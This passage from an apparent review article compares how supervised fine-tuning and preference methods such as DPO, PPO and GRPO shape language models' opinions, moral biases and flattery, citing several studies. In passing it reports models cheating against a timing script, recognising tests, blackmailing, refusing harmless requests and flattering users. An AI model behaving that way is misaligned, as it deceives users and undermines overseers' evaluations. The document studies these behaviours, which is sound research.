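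The differences between the methods may not all come from their objectives. The rewarded stance won every comparison, which in the Bradley-Terry model implies an unlimited lead in score. With enough training, both PPO and DPO should then produce the rewarded stance every time, whatever the penalty, so the table mostly shows how close each method came to that point. DPO also had the advantage of a higher learning rate (the size of each training step), which the researchers list as 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. These are common settings for each method, so the comparison may reflect what happens in practice, but it can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

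PPO's small effect also depended on which demonstrations came first. In models that had trained on Alpaca, PPO that rewarded opposition raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points and to religion by 50. The paper lists identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which model these figures describe. If they are right for either one, PPO doesn't always preserve what SFT taught. This may be because PPO can reward only answers the model writes itself. A model trained on WildChat's refusals might seldom take the rewarded side, while a model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often.

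The stance labels also seem to have worked poorly for some topics. When the researchers used DPO to reward opposition to racism, answers classified as *supporting* racism rose by 18 points. It seems more likely that GPT-4o misinterpreted "support" for this topic than that the training produced racist answers.

### One mixture of opinions, five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the content of the training data more closely. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and kept only those on which the majorities of two groups of Americans answered on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

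For each pair of groups, the researchers used half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. They used language models to help reword each training question in 25 ways. They then varied the share of examples that favored one group's answer from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For example, the 100 training questions about party gave 2,500 examples, and 1,500 of these favored the Democratic answer in a 60% mixture.

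Each method presented the same opinions to the model in a different form. In supervised fine-tuning, the favored group's answer was the demonstration. In DPO, the two groups' answers formed a pair, with the favored group's as the preferred answer. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from the ones with above-average rewards. Here it wrote eight answers, and those that matched the favored group's answer earned a reward.

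Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so most models had no strong preference when the final stage began.

The researchers then counted how often a model's answers matched each group's majority. If it gave the Democratic answer to 72 questions and the Republican answer to 28, its agreement with Democrats was 72%. If 60% of its training examples had favored Democrats, it had amplified the imbalance by 12 points. The table shows this amplification averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups, and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10 and 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points. A negative figure means the model's answers were more balanced than its training data.

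| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, every path amplified the imbalance on average. The only exception among the 45 individual results was a Qwen model that went through SFT, GRPO and DPO on the education questions. On new questions, the models still leaned toward the group that the training data favored, but usually less than the data did. The amplification on covered questions also appeared when the researchers updated all of a model's weights, started from models that already followed instructions, or added five times as many general knowledge questions to the SFT data.

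### What counts as amplification

The scoring method could explain why SFT amplified the imbalance, even though an ideal imitator would copy the proportions in its data. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which is like sampling at a temperature near zero. Suppose 15 of the 25 versions of a question have the Democratic answer and ten have the Republican one. A perfect imitator gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, but this method would score it as Democratic every time because that answer is the most probable. If every question had this split, the imitator's agreement with Democrats would be 100%. The Llama model trained on this mixture reached 72%.

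Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that uses all the probabilities. Amplification persisted but fell for every path, most of all for SFT. But this score compares a model's probabilities with how each group's members answered the survey, and the two groups often answered similarly. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 60% counts as fully Democratic. The second score therefore also can't show whether SFT exaggerated the proportions in its training data.

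The theory predicts that DPO will produce stronger preferences. The researchers set β to 0.1. At that value, if a model starts with equal probabilities for two answers and one wins 60% of the comparisons, the odds for that answer at the optimum are 1.5 to the tenth power, a probability of about 98%. The models' confidence partly fits this prediction. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), confidence after training on a balanced mixture was below 0.25 with SFT alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed. SFT and DPO had similar amplification scores, but the SFT models gave the minority's opinion more probability, so a user who asked several times would be more likely to see it.

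GRPO amplified least, although its objective should have made it amplify most. The researchers used no penalty for leaving the reference model, so the best strategy was to give the majority's answer every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had too little to learn from, because when all eight answers to a prompt are the same, they earn nearly the same reward. This would happen more often after DPO had made the model confident. Because the earlier stages were balanced, a final stage that changes little leaves the model close to neutral, which counts as low amplification. GRPO's results may therefore reflect weak learning more than a fair balance of opinions.

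Training models to reason before they answered also reduced amplification. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning to support each group's answer. On covered questions, the models' agreement with a group then roughly matched its share of the training data. The models were almost certain of their answers after reasoning, so reasoning didn't reduce amplification by making them less certain. Perhaps the first few words of the reasoning commit a model to one side, and that side varies from question to question. A larger share of one group's answers in the training data still produced more agreement with that group.

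It is unclear whether the models learned opinions or option numbers. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the results usually reversed, so that training on more of one group's answers made models agree with that group less. A model that had learned the opinion would have chosen the same answer under its new number. Survey options usually run from one end of a scale to the other, and on 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number. A preference for high numbers could therefore look like an evangelical outlook on new questions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to option order, so this problem isn't specific to the experiment, but it weakens the evidence that the preferences generalized.

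### Overwriting an earlier preference

In the experiments above, the final stage began with a nearly neutral model. To test models that already had a preference, Liu and colleagues first trained Llama models to different levels of agreement with Democrats, from 0 to 99%, and then trained them again on each of the 11 mixtures. The table shows what was needed to make two of these models roughly neutral on the questions covered in training.

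| Second stage | Share of Democratic answers needed, starting from 0% agreement with Democrats | Share needed, starting from 98% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | between 30 and 40% |
| GRPO | no share was enough | 20% or less |

In all 11 starting models, a second round of SFT erased the effects of the first, and the models' answers depended on the new training mixture. DPO retained much more of the starting preference, and after balanced comparisons the models stayed close to where they had begun.

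This difference follows from the objectives. An ideal imitator matches the new data regardless of its starting point, whereas preference optimization adjusts the reference model's probabilities. When each answer wins half the comparisons, there is no evidence that either is better, so DPO leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if they heavily favor one answer. If the reference model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time, that answer must win about 61% of the comparisons to reach a probability of 50% when β is 0.1. A more extreme starting model needs a larger majority.

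GRPO failed completely with the Republican model, which kept giving Republican answers even when only Democratic ones were rewarded. The model presumably almost never wrote a Democratic answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem because both answers are in its training data, whether or not the model would have written them.

The learning rate was again uneven, 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO, so SFT could overwrite more of what came before. The learning rate can't fully explain the DPO results, because DPO did turn the Republican model Democratic when at least 80% of the comparisons favored Democrats. Combining DPO and GRPO usually preserved even more of the starting preference, but the effect of their order varied between models. When DPO came last, for example, seven of the 11 Qwen models couldn't reach neutrality, while all 11 OLMo models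 did.

Askell and colleagues found a possibly related form of persistence in reward models. When they first trained these models on votes and edits from public websites, good-or-bad labels worked better than rankings, even though rankings had shown the clearer advantage in their main experiment. They suggest that rankings create strong preferences that are hard to unlearn quickly, whereas good-or-bad labels teach a model what to look for without committing it to a particular ranking. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation.

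An earlier preference can also leave traces that don't show in a model's answers. Liu and colleagues halved the change that the final training stage had made to each model's weights. In models that a second stage had switched from one party to the other, about half of the answers that matched the new party went back to the old one (59% in models switched to Democratic and 48% in those switched to Republican). In models that had favored the same party throughout, at most 1% changed. Undoing half of the later training should bring back some of the earlier preference, but the result means that two models with the same score can differ in how easily further changes to their weights would alter their answers.

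As in subliminal learning, opinions passed to other models through demonstrations on unrelated subjects. The researchers had pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences answer math, knowledge and language questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' agreement with each group differed in the same direction as their teachers', but by an average of only 1.5 to 5.6 points on covered questions, compared with 63 points between the teachers. A preference that a model learned from comparisons can therefore pass, in small part, to another model through imitation.

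### Data, algorithm and order

Both recent studies suggest that the data matter most for the direction of a model's values. The same base model, trained with the same objective, gave more neutral answers about immigration after training on WildChat and more supportive ones after training on Alpaca. In the experiments with survey answers, changing the SFT data mixture moved agreement with Democrats from 0% to 99%. The choice of training path usually had a smaller effect when the model started out neutral. Averaged over the mixtures, the paths differed in amplification by about 12 points.

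The algorithm matters much more when the model already has a preference. Training the Republican model only on Democratic answers made it Democratic with SFT or DPO but had almost no effect with GRPO. The order of training matters for the same reason. Early demonstrations have a lasting influence when preference optimization follows, because it starts from what the model already does, but that influence can disappear when more demonstrations on the same questions follow.

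This helps explain why Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that later comparisons rarely change them, whereas Liu and colleagues found that DPO could reverse a preference. Every comparison in the survey experiments had a value gap, because the two answers came from groups whose majorities disagreed. When Bhatia's team added a value gap, DPO changed the models' stances too. Values from SFT therefore persist largely because ordinary comparisons seldom have such a gap.

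SFT was the first stage in every path, so neither study tested whether demonstrations have a special role apart from coming first. Liu and colleagues had little choice but to start with SFT, because their base models picked the first option on at least 95% of the questions, which made it impossible to measure the models' opinions. If the imitation objective explains why a second round of SFT erased the effects of the first, demonstrations should also erase preferences learned through DPO. None of the five paths included SFT after DPO, so this prediction remains untested.

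Both studies also measured stated opinions, one by classifying short written answers and the other by recording which numbered option the model chose. A model that opposes the death penalty in a survey might still write a persuasive speech for it, and a model that endorses honesty might deceive someone during a task. Claude 4's behavior with access to tools shows that good conduct in ordinary chats doesn't always extend to other situations.

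AI models, rather than human demonstrators or judges, produced much of the training data. OpenAI models wrote the answers in Alpaca and WildChat, AI ratings determined the winners in UltraFeedback, and a Qwen model wrote both sides of the constructed comparisons. HH-RLHF used human judges. The survey experiments used people's opinions, but those people neither wrote demonstrations nor judged a model's answers.

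Using the same survey answers for both channels was a good way to compare the training methods, but it removed the difference between how people act and what they approve of. The demonstration and the winning answer always came from the same majorities, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn better values from what people approve of than from what they do.

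## Tracing a finished model's moral behavior to its training stage

In the experiments with survey answers, the researchers chose what each training stage would teach. When an assistant is already trained, anyone who wants to know why it refuses, flatters or cheats has to infer the cause, usually by comparing versions of the model from different points in its training. If the base model lacks a habit and the model has it after SFT, the habit appeared during SFT.

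Such a comparison can show at which stage a behavior changed, but not why, since the prompts, the answers or the amount of training could be responsible. The result also depends on the order of the stages. If either demonstrations or preference comparisons alone would stop a model from giving cruel answers to first-time novelists, whichever stage comes first will appear responsible for the whole change.

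Some of the apparent change in moral behavior between a base model and an assistant may come from the assistant being better at answering questions. Researchers get stronger evidence when they alter the training, for example by leaving out a stage or swapping two models' training data.

### Gemini without its later training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual mixture of demonstrations. The team then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

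The team tested the models in four ways. An AI grader judged whether the models made the wrong decision in moral dilemmas about AI conduct, and whether they recognized that they were in a test. The team also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. To test for cheating, the team asked the models to optimize an algorithm against a timing script that they weren't allowed to edit. AI graders also looked for bad behavior in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users.

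The SFT-only and production models had very similar results throughout. The team had not expected this and warns against applying the finding to other model families or assuming it will hold for future versions of Gemini.

Later training was therefore not necessary for most of the behavior that these tests measure. The experiment can't show how much of that behavior came from pretraining and how much from SFT, because it didn't compare either model with its base version. It shows only that Gemini's later stages changed moral behavior little after this particular SFT, not that reinforcement learning is unable to change it.

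The user prompts provide the weakest evidence, because the team thinks many of the flagged responses were false alarms. False alarms can hide a real difference between models. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of both models' responses, true rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would appear as about 2.1% and 2.3%, even though one model misbehaves three times as often as the other.

### A bias toward doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) traces two faults in models' moral advice back to fine-tuning. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result. The other is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has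 a serious problem. A model gives contradictory advice if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it.

The researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in the United States. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that helps many people. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The models' yes-no bias ranged from 9.8% to 33.7%.

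Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data about how people behave in psychology experiments. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to cause the biases. It matters what the model learns from it, and the chatbot had learned how a chatbot ought to answer.

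Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's responses are not enough to detect and avoid such biases. That may be right, but this experiment doesn't show that ratings caused the biases. Fine-tuning for chatbot use normally includes both demonstrations and preference comparisons, and we can't separate their effects using the three versions of Llama.

Another possibility is that the pretrained model had the same leaning but was too undecided to show it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a formula that makes this easy to see:

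P(choosing a course of action) = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, m is how far the wording pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its stance changes. Suppose the model has no stance on a dilemma (θ = 0) and two wordings push its answer by 0.2 in opposite directions. If s is 1, the wordings give probabilities of 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. If s is 0.1, they give 88% and 12%, a gap of 76 points. Fine-tuning that only made a model more decisive, by lowering s, could therefore turn a small bias into a large one. Huang tested only finished models, so whether this happened in Llama is unknown.

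Huang's results also suggest that an apparent yes-no bias can combine preferences for a verdict, a word and an option's position. Huang separated these by varying the questions, the answer labels and their order across 18 dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, nearly all of it toward the word "no" and the option printed last. It had almost no preference for rejecting the proposed action. GPT-5.6 Luna had little apparent bias (−0.08), but balancing the words and positions revealed a preference of +0.42 for the approving verdict. Researchers who compare training stages using yes-or-no questions could easily mistake a preference for certain words for a change in moral judgment.

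Omission bias has held up better in a larger test. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize the earlier work for using only 13 pairs of dilemmas and few models. They built 218 pairs in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one version of a dilemma, a friend waits for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, he will do it unless someone stops him. If a model recommends doing nothing in both versions, its answers are inconsistent about whether the deer should be killed.

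All eight models did this, at rates ranging from 6% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral philosophies disagreed. The average was about 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones. The rate also varied greatly with model size, from 49% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 11% for the version with 70 billion, so fine-tuning is at best an incomplete explanation for omission bias.

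### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Most of these aren't moral biases, although the list includes stereotyping and favoring one's own group.

The researchers started with two open models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of demonstrations. The table shows three biases before and after fine-tuning. A score of zero means no bias, and a negative score means a bias opposite to the usual human one. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

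| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Next, they trained each base model on each set of demonstrations three times, with different random seeds. For the first two biases in the table, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever demonstrations they were trained on. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same demonstrations did. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by demonstrations 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other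 people had fine-tuned.

The fit of 0.104 is the best of the three but still loose. The base models differed in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" here covers all three. To save money, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They did not train any of their own models on preference comparisons.

### How both findings can be right

The belief bias scores for valid arguments show how both conclusions can be true. The two models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, so by a before-and-after comparison like the one with Llama, nearly all of each model's bias came from fine-tuning. But swapping the demonstrations usually left the direction of the bias unchanged, so the difference between the models came mainly from their base models.

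Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias from pretraining that later training makes visible. Their data fit that description, but a latent bias is hard to test for separately because it barely shows in the base model's answers. An equally good description is that the two stages interact, in which case neither stage accounts for a fixed share of the result.

Studies disagree about how much the fine-tuning data matter. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 and Centaur started from the same model, yet only one had the moral biases. Google DeepMind's filtering study likewise found that training one Gemini base model on different answers could cause or prevent blackmail. Itzhak and colleagues found that fine-tuning data make only minor adjustments, but the two sets of demonstrations they swapped were both general collections for teaching models to follow instructions. Their finding may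 not extend to data with a stronger moral signal, or to data meant to imitate people rather than assistants.

### Honesty and kindness during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked models during preference optimization. In their test stories, someone who has baked a bad cake or written a bad poem asks a speaker for an opinion. The model is given the speaker's private star rating and chooses one of eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind often choose an indirect remark, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing".

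The researchers fitted the models' choices to a formula developed to explain such choices in people:

P(remark) ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression])

The first term measures how accurately the remark conveys the speaker's opinion, and the second measures how good it is likely to make the listener feel. The third measures how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights show how much each term counts in a model's choices, and α shows how consistently the model picks the remark that scores highest under those weights.

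Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on comparisons from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO or PPO, which makes eight combinations. The weights the models placed on values such as information and kindness changed most in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more on kindness, but Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset and either method. The researchers therefore suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the comparisons or the algorithm.

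Their "base models", however, were the finished instruction-following versions of Qwen and Llama, so we can't tell whether the lasting difference between them comes from pretraining, earlier demonstrations or earlier comparisons. The result is still good evidence that a round of training on ordinary comparisons doesn't erase the effects of earlier training, which agrees with *Value Drifts*.

The design is also unusual in that every model went through SFT on the winning answers from the comparisons before preference optimization, so each model first learned from the judges' choices as demonstrations. In the PPO runs, the same reward model then scored answers for both datasets. Any differences between the datasets in those runs must therefore have come from their prompts or from the SFT on winning answers. At least part of the apparent effect of preference data may have come from imitation.

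### Whose opinions the early models resembled

An older study shows the same attribution problems in political opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Human feedback seemed to move models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table shows scores for an OpenAI base model and an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means the model's probabilities match the group's answers exactly.

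| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The later model was closest to liberals, but it resembled every group less than the base model did. Resemblance fell about twice as much for very conservative people (0.111) as for liberals (0.053).

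The score also favors models that spread their probability across answers. Suppose 60% of a group chooses the first of two answers. A model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.9 for that group, while one that always gives the group's favorite answer scores 0.6. Text-davinci-003 was often this one-sided and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Some of its lower scores therefore reflect a loss of variety rather than a shift in which answers it favors, although that wouldn't explain why scores for conservatives fell more.

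The models that Santurkar and colleagues studied are long obsolete. Their study also can't show which training stage was responsible, because it puts models trained on demonstrations and models trained with reinforcement learning in one "human feedback" group. They warn that one of their supposed base models may also have had instruction training.

The closest recent counterpart, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), compares matched pairs of base and post-trained models using free-form answers, which avoids bias toward the first option. But it tests how well models can reproduce a population's range of opinions, not whose opinions they express by default, so it isn't a direct replication. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gives one reason to suspect preference comparisons, since reward models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others'. However, the match depended more on the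 reward model than on the group.

### Old comparisons in new demonstrations

All these methods treat SFT as the stage where a model imitates demonstrations and preference optimization as the stage where judges' preferences shape it. That division no longer holds when an earlier assistant writes the demonstrations, which may explain some of the sycophancy that open models showed after SFT.

In the novel example, preference optimization with β = 0.2 raised flattery from 30% to 79%. The developer then has this model, the old assistant, write demonstrations for a new model whose base version also flatters 30% of the time. If the new model imitates those demonstrations perfectly, it will flatter 79% of the time without having been trained on any comparisons.

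Someone who compares the new model's stages will conclude that SFT added 49 points of flattery. If the developer then trains the model on the same judges' comparisons, flattery rises to 97%, and preference optimization appears to add only 18 points. These measurements are correct, but the judges are responsible for both increases. A behavior that first appears during SFT may therefore come from earlier preference comparisons that shaped the demonstrations.

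Judges also influence demonstrations when a developer selects them by reward score or, as Murthy and colleagues did, trains on the winning answers.

Moral behavior learned by imitation also influences preference training, because the answers that judges compare, the AI judges and the reward models all come from language models that first learned by imitation. A change during preference optimization may therefore be partly due to pretraining text or earlier demonstrations.

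If earlier versions of Gemini, already trained on comparisons, wrote or selected part of the SFT mixture, then the SFT-only models in the Gemini result had also learned from judges' preferences, and the later stages may have had little left to add. SFT would still be a good place to intervene, as Google DeepMind concluded, but it would be wrong to infer that judges' preferences hardly matter. A developer that replaced biased judges could still pass those judges' preferences on to new models for as long as it used the old demonstrations.

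Nobody has measured how large this effect is in a commercial assistant. In the survey experiments, opinions passed only weakly between models through answers on unrelated subjects, but demonstrations about the novel would contain the flattery itself. Google DeepMind's filtering study can't settle the question, because the models that wrote its answers differed in all of their training, not just in their judges.

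### An experiment to separate the two

A cleaner experiment would start with identical copies of one SFT model, to be used as teachers. One copy would get no further training. The others would go through the same preference optimization on the same pairs of answers, and only the judges' verdicts would differ. One would learn from judges who slightly prefer flattery, another from judges who slightly prefer honesty, and a third from random verdicts, which would reveal any side effects of the procedure itself.

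Each teacher then answers the same prompts, and a fresh base model, the student, learns from each set of answers through ordinary SFT. The table shows the formulas' predictions for the novel, assuming each student imitates its teacher perfectly. The last column shows the predictions after adding a round of preference optimization on comparisons from the judges who prefer flattery.

| Teacher's training on comparisons | Student's flattery after SFT | After its own comparisons |
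|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 79% |
| Judges choose flattery 60% of the time | 79% | 97% |
| Judges choose honesty 60% of the time | 6% | 33% |

If the students flattered equally after SFT, the flattery would have to come from something they share, such as pretraining or the prompts. If they differed as in the middle column, the cause would be the verdicts given to their teachers, even though the students had seen only demonstrations. A real result would probably fall in between, and the spread between the students would measure how much of the judges' preference passes to them through the demonstrations. Adding a student trained on answers people wrote without a chatbot's help would show how far even the first teacher's demonstrations differ from human ones.

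The studies above suggest some precautions. The students should answer in their own words and face each dilemma in more than one wording, so that a tendency to answer "no" isn't mistaken for a moral view. Each version needs several training runs, because Itzhak and colleagues found that a bias could be near zero with one random seed and much larger with another. Adding students from a different model family would help separate what the answers openly express from any hidden signal. The base model should be trained on text written before chatbots became common, because later text may include answers that earlier judges helped shape.

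Researchers could run this experiment with small open models. To apply the result to a commercial assistant, its developer would also need to know which model wrote each demonstration, which preference comparisons that model had learned from, and whether a reward model had selected the demonstration.
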